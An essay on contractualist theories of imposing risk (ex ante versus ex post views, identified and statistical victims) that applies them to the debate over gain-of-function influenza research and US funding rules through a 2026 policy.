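Random failure and genetic failure both lead to about 1,000 deaths, so netting treats them alike, but Frick treats them differently. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the reasoning by rating a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. With genetic failure, each of the 1,000 known children loses 8 compared with the paralysing vaccine, while every other child gains only 2. A contractualist compares one child's complaint with another's and chooses the paralysing vaccine.

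With random failure, each child's expected value is 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, against 8 for the paralysing vaccine. If Ann were the only sick child, a doctor who cared only about Ann's interests would pick random failure. Adding more children in the same position gives the doctor no reason to change, so Frick concludes that the doctor should choose random failure for all million. The doctor could then tell any bereaved parents that, when the choice had to be made, this vaccine was the best one for their child. This argument from the single-person case supports the ex ante Pareto principle, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative does.

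The rating of 8 is too low for most people, because it implies that Ann should accept almost a 20 percent chance of death to keep the use of her leg. But the argument works for any rating below 9.99. Scanlon's 1998 book used ex post reasoning, and Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

The argument also fits Britain's age rule for AstraZeneca's vaccine, because while infections were rare, a doctor considering only one patient in their twenties would also have chosen a different vaccine.

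### The ex post view and ordinary risks

An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine over random failure. The chance that random failure kills nobody is less than 1 in 10^400, so at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. Even if random failure killed only one child in 100,000, an ex post contractualist would paralyse a leg in each of a million children to prevent about ten deaths.

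The usual objection to the ex post view is that it rules out much of ordinary life. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt, and losing an arm is far worse than missing a flight, so the view implies that flying is wrong. It also rules out driving, since some pedestrians are likely to die in any city that allows cars.

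Rahul Kumar, an ex ante contractualist, is more moderate. He would permit flying if airlines take due care and anyone the debris injures can claim compensation. Endörfer doubts that the ex ante view can justify the second condition. A payment of $500,000 to each injured person and a payment of $0.50 to everyone under the flight path have the same expected value. If the advance payment rose to $1, someone who judged only by expected value would prefer it. A farmer who then lost an arm would have received a dollar and could claim nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous.

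Most people would rather have insurance than the dollar, so the ex ante view would usually support paying the injured after all. Endörfer replies that even a cautious person would prefer the advance payment if it were large enough. The ex post view more easily explains why the injured should be paid, since full payment removes their complaint and makes flying permissible. But no payment can remove the complaint of someone killed by the debris.

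The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both complaints about the harms people actually suffer and complaints about the risks they live under. This takes into account both the injured farmer and the neighbours who were never hit, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind of complaint counts.

### Deciding as if we knew who would lose

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she must give both the same medicine. The safe medicine would leave both children with considerably impaired sight, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The risky medicine would leave one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get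 the better result. The risky medicine therefore has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so it is the better prospect for both.

If Teresa knew that Adam would be lucky, she would be choosing between a medicine that gives both children 0.8 and one that gives Adam 1 and Bill 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should then choose the equal medicine, because the worse-off child's interests deserve extra weight. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she should make the same choice. Since she would choose the equal medicine whatever she learned, she should choose it now.

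The argument depends on giving that extra weight to the worse off. Someone who weighed gains and losses equally would compare 1.65 with 1.6 and choose the risky medicine with or without the information. It also matters whether a fair chance has value for the child who loses, as Diamond's kidney example suggests. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that, if it does, Teresa should count that chance as part of the outcomes she compares, and the risky medicine might then be better.

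Their real-world example is breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US expert panel advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would end up among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest that officials might spend resources on making the test less burdensome, even if every woman's prospects became slightly worse because other services had less money. They do not conclude that doctors should recommend a test whose expected harms to the patient outweigh its expected benefits.

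Judging by prospects also requires choosing how to describe the people affected. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adapts a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani in which a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor does not know which patient has which. The treatment will help the patient with one disease and harm the patient with the other. Deborah and Eric each have a 50% chance of benefiting when described by name, but when they are described by disease, one is sure to gain and the other is sure to lose.

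Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the principle is incomplete because it does not specify the descriptions of people under which their prospects must improve. If a policy only has to improve everyone's prospects under some description, the principle becomes a version of utilitarianism. For example, if a lottery gives each person a numbered ticket, ticket-holder 1 is equally likely to be anyone, as Harsanyi's impartial observer is, so a policy that raises average well-being improves every ticket-holder's prospects. Mahtani favours requiring that prospects improve under every description. This is more faithful to the idea of benefiting each person, but if "the child whom the vaccine will fail" is an acceptable description, Frick's random-failure vaccine does not satisfy the principle.

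### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is someone whose name we know before we decide. A statistical victim is someone we expect to die, though we don't know who it will be. The ex ante view gives much more protection to identified victims, because their complaint is against near-certain death and everyone else's is against a small risk.

Suppose a health service can cure one dying patient or vaccinate a million people, each of whom has a 5 in a million chance of dying of a preventable disease. Vaccination would save five people, but the ex ante view favours the patient. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the general difficulty the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population does little for each person in it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions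 in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to make it match them all.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view depends too much on whether we know the victims' names. Suppose doctors have found that exactly 1,000 of Frick's million children have the genes that make a vaccine fail, but a computer failure destroys the list of names. Each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of having been on the list, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If technicians recovered the list, the view would forbid the vaccine, though nothing about the children had changed.

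In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, and someone must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25. Shooting at Zeta's box will kill her, while shooting at the others will disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life rated 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist saves Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the fatal one, each hostage's expected rating is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. The ex ante view then permits choosing the fatal shot.

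Defenders could answer that information often changes what we should do, as when a test shows that a patient is allergic to a drug. But the allergy test helps the doctor treat the patient, whereas the only difference in the villain's case is whether anyone knows the victim's name.

Frick's position on testing is easier to accept. If a test to find out who will die would be too expensive, a doctor may use the vaccine without it, and can say that everyone's prospects were good given reasonable limits on the cost of finding out more. WHO's testing rule for the dengue vaccine had a similar exception for places where tests were impractical.

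Steuwer distinguishes between two kinds of probability instead of asking whether the victims can be named. If a child's genes already determine that a vaccine will fail, the child is doomed, and the 0.1 percent figure reflects only our ignorance. If the failure is truly random, the child had a good chance of living and is merely unlucky. Steuwer would discount the complaint only in the random case, so whether we know the victims' names would make no difference.

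The distinction explains a wartime story that the mathematician Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Only a quarter of the bomber pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific survived their missions. A proposed alternative would have sent half of them, chosen by lot, on one-way flights with heavier bombs and spared the rest. Before the draw, this would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the base rejected the plan, which Steuwer attributes to horror at dooming the men who lost. Defenders of the ex ante view have to explain why the draw would not have justified the flights. Frick requires every step to be justifiable when it is taken, so the lottery cannot excuse the later order to fly to certain death.

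In practice, doctors seldom know whether a rare side effect comes from chance or from some hidden feature of the patient. Rüger also doubts that truly random events exist at the physical level. If they don't, every victim was bound to be harmed, and Steuwer's view gives no reason to discount anyone's complaint.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that people who certainly exist take priority over people who may not. In one example, someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person, or destroy a box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualism asks us to justify ourselves to actual people, and the box may be empty. But the argument seems to support the same choice if the box might contain a hundred people, which raises the expected deaths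 from destroying it from one-sixth to almost seventeen. Zameska accepts that some readers may treat this as a reason to give up contractualism.

### When the people at risk gain nothing

Frick's single-person argument applies only when each exposed person gains on balance. A doctor who cared only about one child would accept a 0.1 percent risk of death to save the child's leg, but nobody who cared only about one exposed person in the invented programme would accept a 2 in a million risk of death for no benefit. The same is true of people who live under a flight path but never fly, or a villager far from any laboratory who would never receive the resulting vaccine. Their interests conflict with the beneficiaries' interests from the start, so a policy-maker cannot tell them that the policy gave them the best prospects.

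The ex ante contractualist can still compare complaints. Each beneficiary faces an extra 10 in a million chance of death every year without the programme, while each exposed person faces an extra 2 in a million with it. The beneficiaries' complaint is stronger, so the programme is permissible, though for a weaker reason than Frick gave for the vaccine.

This comparison ignores how many people are on each side. If 5 billion people were exposed instead of 5 million, with the same risk to each, the programme would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year to save 100. The result of the ex ante comparison would be the same, but under netting, the programme would be unacceptable. Small individual risks are therefore a poor defence for an activity that could harm most of the world.

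### Independent and shared risks

On the ex post view, the deaths themselves matter, but the right choice still depends on how the risks are linked. Suppose a government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. One will cause a man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg. The other will give each of a million other people a 1 in a million chance of death. Steuwer discusses similar choices, partly taken from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, that involve the 40 million people of California. In every row of this table, the expected number of deaths is one.

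| How the risk reaches people | Nobody dies | One person dies | Two or more die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw kills exactly one of the million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person faces a separate risk | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| One event kills everybody or nobody | 99.9999% | 0% | 0.0001% |

If the risks are separate, the chance that everybody survives is 0.999999 raised to the power of one million, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent. If the risk is shared, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies, but if one person dies, all million do.

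An ex post contractualist must decide how to treat deaths that are likely but not certain. Counting only certain deaths would make the view depend on trivial details, since even a draw that almost always kills one person might have a tiny chance of jamming. Steuwer therefore suggests ranking the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and discounting each position's complaint by the chance that its occupant dies. With separate risks, that chance is 63 percent for the worst-off position and 26 percent for the second worst-off. With a shared risk, it is 1 in a million for every position.

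| Theory | Random draw | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | Take the leg | Take the leg | Take the leg |
| Ex ante contractualism | Impose the risk | Impose the risk | Impose the risk |
| Ex post contractualism, discounted | Take the leg | Take the leg | Impose the risk |
| Full-information argument | Take the leg | No answer | No answer |

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't settle what to do about separate risks, because Teresa would take the leg if she knew somebody was going to die and would impose the risk if she knew nobody was. For a shared risk, they acknowledge that the argument doesn't settle cases where everyone does well or badly together.

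Steuwer defends the ex ante answer to the random draw by arguing that the eventual victim, who faced only a tiny risk, would not have been allowed to protect herself from it if that meant Johnson lost his leg. It would therefore be odd if a stranger with no reason to favour her were required to do this for her. The argument works for each of the million people separately, but it allows the government to keep making the same choice until doing so has probably killed many people.

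The discounted ex post view makes the catastrophe the easiest of the three risks to justify. The Dutch rule on hazardous plants does the reverse by giving large accidents extra weight. To treat equal expected deaths equally, an ex post contractualist would have to add up a million tiny complaints, much as a broadcaster might add up the annoyance of World Cup viewers. One reply is that a small risk of death is more serious than annoyance because the claim behind it is a claim to life. But an ex ante contractualist can give the same reply and add up the risks in all three cases, which removes much of the reason to prefer the ex post view.

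The philosopher Victor Tadros would instead accept some difference between the cases, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid an option that is certain to kill. He prefers a gamble that will kill either nobody or two people to the certain death of one person, when the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. This preference agrees with the side of Keeney's conflict that favours equal risks. Steuwer objects that a person's death is no less bad for them if somebody else dies too.

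The discounted ex post view's verdict can also depend on the size of the group. Suppose a pollutant in the groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger, and a chemical that removes it gives each of the 40 million residents a separate 1 in 40 million chance of death. Across the state, the chance of at least one death is 63 percent, so the view forbids the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1 percent, which may be small enough to permit it. If every district decided for itself, all of them might use the chemical, though each Californian would face the same risk and get the same benefit as if the state had approved it. Safety regulators face the same problem when they choose between setting a limit for one factory and setting one for a whole industry.

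The version of the invented programme with 5 billion exposed people combines both problems, since these people gain nothing and a single event threatens all of them. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a billion people. On the discounted ex post view, the worst-off victim's complaint is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, while some beneficiary would almost certainly die if the programme were cancelled. The programme is therefore permissible on this view too, although it would cause a hundred times as many expected deaths as it prevents.

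Suppose a policy would spare 10 million people a 10 in a million risk of death but impose a 2 in a million risk of death on 5 billion others. A contractualist who wants to reject it has to consider how many people have claims on each side. Limited aggregation, which adds up only claims of comparable strength, would reject the policy if it measured each person's claim by their prospects. The smaller risk is a fifth of the larger one, which is probably close enough to count, and the 5 billion weaker claims would far outweigh the 10 million stronger ones.

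## How were the risks and benefits of making pathogens more dangerous weighed?

Gain-of-function research closely resembles the version of the hypothetical programme that exposed 5 billion people. Between 2014 and 2016 the US government commissioned an assessment of this research, which estimated the risks but few of the benefits. The debate has since moved to which experiments the government should refuse to fund.

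### From the ferret experiments to the funding pause

H5N1 bird influenza has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general result with a different experiment. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the US government funded the work. Both teams used ferrets, whose influenza infections most resemble human ones, to find out whether H5N1 could evolve into a pandemic strain in nature, and the results suggested that it could.

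The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) at first advised the researchers to leave out the detailed methods because somebody might use them to make a weapon. It later approved revised versions, which journals published in full in 2012. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments, and resumed them in early 2013.

By then the critics were as worried about accidents as about weapons. Fouchier had called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His team worked at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, one level below the strictest containment, and some critics thought the work required level 4. Defenders answered that extra precautions, such as vaccinating the staff, made the laboratory as safe as level 4. Selgelid reports that some also argued that requiring level 4 everywhere would unfairly exclude poorer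 countries from the research. But if the virus escaped, people in those countries would be among the victims too, so fairness to their scientists may conflict with fairness to everyone else there.

In 2014, mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories became public. That October, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for recommendations and hired the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

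### Two estimates of the chance of an accident

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published the best-known assessment of the danger. They estimated that a laboratory doing such research had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a pandemic, which would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people.

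Lipsitch and Inglesby started from reports to CDC by American laboratories that handled especially dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in level 3 laboratories caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They assumed that an infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak, which put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.01 to about 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. A second calculation, based on infections at a US government research institute, gave 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year.

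Multiplying the two ends of the first range by the two death tolls gives 200 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The summary that Selgelid quotes has 2,000 at the low end, which would fit a pandemic that killed 20 million people. The assumptions behind the estimate also fit a toll of about that size, since a virus that infected 24 percent of 7 billion people and killed 1 percent of those infected would cause about 17 million deaths. The lower death toll of 2 million may therefore be a slip.

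In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier objected that these averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He started with the same infections, counted per worker, and lowered his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in seven steps.

| Reason for the reduction | Chance divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 | Zero cases, treated as fewer than one |
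| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, and trained staff working in pairs | 10 | Fouchier's assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | Effectiveness of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| Infected staff would give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, drawing on studies of vaccines and drugs |
| Quarantine after any suspected exposure | About 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
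| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | Fouchier's assumption |

Together, these seven steps divide the chance by about 11 million. At the high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for an uncontrolled outbreak, each worker has about a 1 in 29,000 chance per year of setting off a pandemic before the steps are applied, and 3 in a trillion afterward. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the chance for the whole laboratory was 3 in 100 billion a year, or one event in about 33 billion years.

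In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) concentrated on the first step, the rate of laboratory infections. If no infections occur in N laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ N, because a rate that high would produce no infections about 5 percent of the time. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, three-quarters of their original figure. They also pointed to accidental infections in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain, and to widespread underreporting. Fouchier acknowledged that the 2,044 laboratory-years included some at other safety levels, so the true rate in level 3 laboratories must have been higher.

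The evidence on what happens after an infection is also limited. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that US laboratories recorded 11 infections at all safety levels from 2004 to 2010, and that none spread to anybody else. If each infection had a 5 percent chance of spreading, there was a 57 percent chance that none would, so the record fits the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumption and seems to rule out the high end. But none of the 11 infections involved a virus, so they are weak evidence about an influenza strain that scientists have made contagious.

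A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplies the steps as if each safeguard would fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, so that both measures failed together, and everything else worked as Fouchier says, the expected interval would fall from 33 billion years to roughly 670 million. This one modest change leaves the risk tiny but makes it about fifty times larger. The calculation also leaves out theft, sabotage and mislabelled samples sent to other laboratories.

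The two estimates also describe different laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby's average includes ordinary facilities, whereas Fouchier's figure applies to a single, unusually careful laboratory. He wanted research to restart only in laboratories with comparable safeguards. This matters if other laboratories copy the work. If 99 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier believes his to be and one had a 0.01 percent yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the combined yearly chance would be almost exactly 0.01 percent. A government that permits a type of experiment therefore has to consider the least careful laboratory that will do it.

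Fouchier also disputed the estimated death toll. He considered it unlikely that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread as well among people, and he noted that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The 60 percent fatality rate for H5N1 comes from laboratory-confirmed cases and leaves out untested people with mild illness. Lipsitch and Galvani cite the 1977 influenza strain as a precedent. Fouchier answered that researchers then worked with little containment and tested live strains on people, so the case could not show that a virus had escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory.

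### An assessment with only one side in numbers

In 2016, Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as dangerous as accidents. It also estimated that a laboratory outbreak of an unmodified influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying these ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from accidents alone.

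As planned, Gryphon mostly described in words how the research might help with vaccines, drugs, surveillance and planning. These benefits can't be netted against the risks, because a figure such as 80,000 expected deaths can't be subtracted from a description such as "better surveillance". Selgelid adds that putting numbers on everything would still not settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Vaccines and surveillance are valuable because they protect health, but people reasonably disagree about whether scientific knowledge is also valuable for its own sake, and if it is, somebody must decide how much of it is worth a life.

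Analysts can still calculate how large the benefit would have to be for the research to break even, known as the switching value. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years. If a laboratory pandemic were as deadly as a natural one, accidents would add between 0.06 and 3 percent to expected pandemic deaths, based on Gryphon's range. The research would have to reduce deaths from natural pandemics by at least that proportion. Counting misuse as well doubles these figures. If misuse is counted and the laboratory strain is ten times as deadly as a natural one, the research would have to prevent between 1.2 and 60 percent of natural pandemic deaths.

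The calculation changes again if the benefits reach only some people. Suppose the richest eighth of the world's population got all the resulting vaccines, while natural and laboratory pandemics threatened everyone equally. To offset deaths from accidents alone, the research would have to reduce that group's deaths from natural pandemics by 0.5 to 24 percent. Even then, seven out of eight victims of an accident would come from the rest of the world, which would have gained nothing.

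NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It could reach that conclusion by comparing the risks of different experiments, without knowing how large the benefits were.

### Would the research help?

Defenders of the ferret experiments expected the results to help scientists learn which changes to look for in wild viruses, and to give vaccine makers a head start. Critics doubted both benefits. A natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory one. Selgelid cites Lipsitch and Galvani's point that surveillance is too weak to find such a strain in time, and adds that the 2009 swine flu showed how little could be done to contain a pandemic once it had begun. Vaccine companies are also unlikely to make or stockpile a vaccine for a strain that does not yet exist in nature. Lipsitch argued in Scientific American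 during the funding pause that scientists trying to predict pandemics had never identified a strain as risky before it caused one.

Lipsitch and Galvani also questioned whether ferret results apply to people. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between humans, and a mutation that has an effect in one strain may have none in another. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale replied that if ferret results are a poor guide to humans, the supposed danger of the new virus is doubtful too.

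The reply has some merit, but uncertainty may reduce the benefits more than the risks. If the ferret virus has a 10 percent chance of being able to spread among people, an escape still has a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic. But a warning sign that is right only 10 percent of the time might never persuade a government to cull millions of birds or pay for a vaccine. Fouchier faces a similar difficulty, because he counts the virus's adaptation to ferrets as a reason to expect less harm while also maintaining that the experiments reveal something useful about human pandemics.

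Casadevall and his colleagues put more weight on knowledge. They argued that only these experiments could show with certainty that H5N1 could produce variants that spread between mammals, and that this knowledge may prove useful decades later in ways nobody can predict. The ethicist Nicholas Evans accepted that knowledge matters but asked defenders of the experiments to state whether they valued it for itself or for its uses. If they valued it for its uses, he argued, the benefits depend on whether a country has the hospitals, factories and political will to turn a discovery into protection. The same point supports Charo's expectation that richer people will benefit most, because the institutions Evans lists are strongest in rich countries.

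Lipsitch and Galvani wanted each study judged by its marginal benefit, meaning what it adds beyond safer alternatives. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a 1947 set of principles for experiments on people. If safer methods would provide four-fifths of the benefit, only the remaining fifth can justify the added danger.

Defenders compare the risk from the experiments with the risk from nature. Fouchier wrote that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who thinks policymakers worry too much about research when viruses are evolving all around us in "nature's gigantic lab". The natural danger is a strong reason to spend money on pandemic preparedness, but whether it supports making new strains depends on how much the experiments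 reduce that danger, which the two sides dispute.

### Selgelid's eight principles

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, commissioned Selgelid's ethical analysis to help NSABB with its recommendations. Selgelid proposed eight principles for judging whether a risky study is acceptable. The first two are that the question should be important (the "research imperative") and that the study should be likely to answer it and bring benefits that outweigh the risks ("proportionality"). Two others are that no less risky study should offer the same benefit, and that a danger people could control counts for less than one they could not.

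The fifth principle, justice, concerns people who would bear the risk without benefiting or being compensated. The remaining three are about how officials decide. Policy should reflect the public's values and attitudes to risk, and it should rest on better evidence, including evidence about who is likely to benefit or be harmed. Because the effects are global, a study is more acceptable the more widely other countries accept it.

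Selgelid meant these criteria as scales, so a study can do better or worse on each. A study that did badly on justice could make up for it with a vital question and excellent containment, so the framework never rules out imposing a risk on people who gain nothing. It also assigns no weights to the criteria, so two committees could apply it carefully and still disagree. But a committee using it must find out who gains and who is exposed before reaching a decision, which a comparison of total risks with total benefits does not require.

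Whether a laboratory could afford to compensate for the risk it creates depends heavily on the disputed probabilities. Suppose it had to pay $14.2 million, the American value of a statistical life, for each expected death. The lowest result from Lipsitch and Inglesby's ranges, 200 deaths per laboratory-year, would mean paying about $2.8 billion a year, which would close the laboratory. With Fouchier's probability, it would pay about $600,000 a year, which a large grant might cover. That figure assumes a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, a toll Fouchier thought unrealistic.

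### US rules from 2017 to 2025

HHS adopted a new framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. Funding agencies would flag proposals that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, and an HHS committee would review them. The criteria included whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. They also required the research to be ethically justifiable and listed justice among the values to consider, so reviewers could ask who would benefit and who would be exposed to the risks.

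The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the committee reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. It also reports that the committee never examined NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials maintained that this work did not meet the government's definition. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in the New York Times, other critics complained that reviews took place largely in secret and ignored research that the US government did not fund.

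The COVID-19 pandemic made the question far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from the Wuhan laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, to take effect a year later. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave them an A minus, praising their clarity but regretting that the public would still learn little about the reviews. Gronvall, who had often disagreed with him, was also largely positive. In a New York Times essay that July, Lipsitch and two colleagues argued that the rules would greatly improve oversight (summarised in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *New policy would boost oversight of risky research*, 2024).

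President Trump replaced this approach in May 2025, the month the rules were due to take effect. In Executive Order 14292, he told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several experts told the journal Science that its vague wording could stop safe and valuable studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By September 2025 agencies had missed the order's deadlines, and the policy did not appear until the following summer.

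### The 2026 policy

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the earlier frameworks. They relied largely on lists of pathogens, whereas the new policy covers any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

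1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated.

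Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of natural life. In theory they could threaten all life on Earth, but Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the policy, reports that scientists disagree about whether to ban work on them now. The seventh outcome covers projects like the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

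Nearly every study of drug resistance or infection could involve one of the seven outcomes, so the policy's scope depends mostly on the second condition. The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial harm to an important system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The policy specifies neither a number of deaths nor a probability, whereas Britain's criterion for industrial accidents gives both, at 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the policy, an experiment need only be one that "could" lead to substantial harm, and a cautious official might think that is true of almost any work on a serious disease.

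The definition mentions benefits only in a footnote, which tells readers to weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm to society. The footnote does not explain who should do this weighing or whether a large enough benefit can take a study out of the banned category. If it can, the ban still depends on comparing risks and benefits. Otherwise the weighing seems to have no purpose, since the policy says elsewhere that research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should never go ahead.

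The definition also depends on how scientists change a pathogen, which is only part of the danger. The 1977 influenza strain closely resembled viruses from around 1950, so a laboratory could have released it without enhancing it. Gryphon's estimate of 4 million to 80 million deaths was also for unmodified influenza. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government says that covering it would require further legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational work, unless that work involves countries or institutions that the government considers a threat.

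Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding after review. The lead scientist must decide in writing whether a proposal belongs in this category. If it does, the scientist and the institution's review committee prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis. Once an agency is considering funding the proposal, the scientist and committee add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared outside the category. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

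The policy calls this body an independent third party, but funding agencies set it up and its members are officials and experts, so it is more independent of the applicants than of the government. Its main job is to make sure that a study is not banned research. Agency heads can request an expedited review, which takes at most 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the research is either necessary for responding to a declared emergency or critical to national security. In that case, officials weigh the risks and benefits before the reviewers begin.

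No step requires anybody to ask who would benefit. The table sets Selgelid's principles beside the closest provisions in the policy.

| Principle | Closest provision in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | Faster review for emergencies and national security |
| Proportionality | Risk-benefit assessments by the scientist and the institution |
| Minimising risks | Safeguards and changes to the experiment, but no required comparison with safer methods |
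| Manageable risks | A plan for reducing risk, which the institution reviews every year |
| Justice | None |
| Democracy | Yearly public reports, and encouragement to put local residents on institutions' committees |
| Evidence | Yearly agency reports, with any suggestions for better assessment |
| International outlook | Limits on funding abroad, but no consultation with other countries that share the risk |

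The review body must include expertise in ethics and will write its own criteria, so it could add a question about who gains. The policy it works under gives it little encouragement to do so, because the stated aim is to protect Americans. Foreigners would still benefit from the ban, because it would also protect them from viruses that laboratories would otherwise make.

### Reactions and delays

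HHS and NIH welcomed the policy. Supporters of a strict ban can argue that refusing to fund the most dangerous work is wiser than weighing each case with invented numbers, since nobody can measure the benefits and the worst outcome is a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the banned categories are too broad and would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill.

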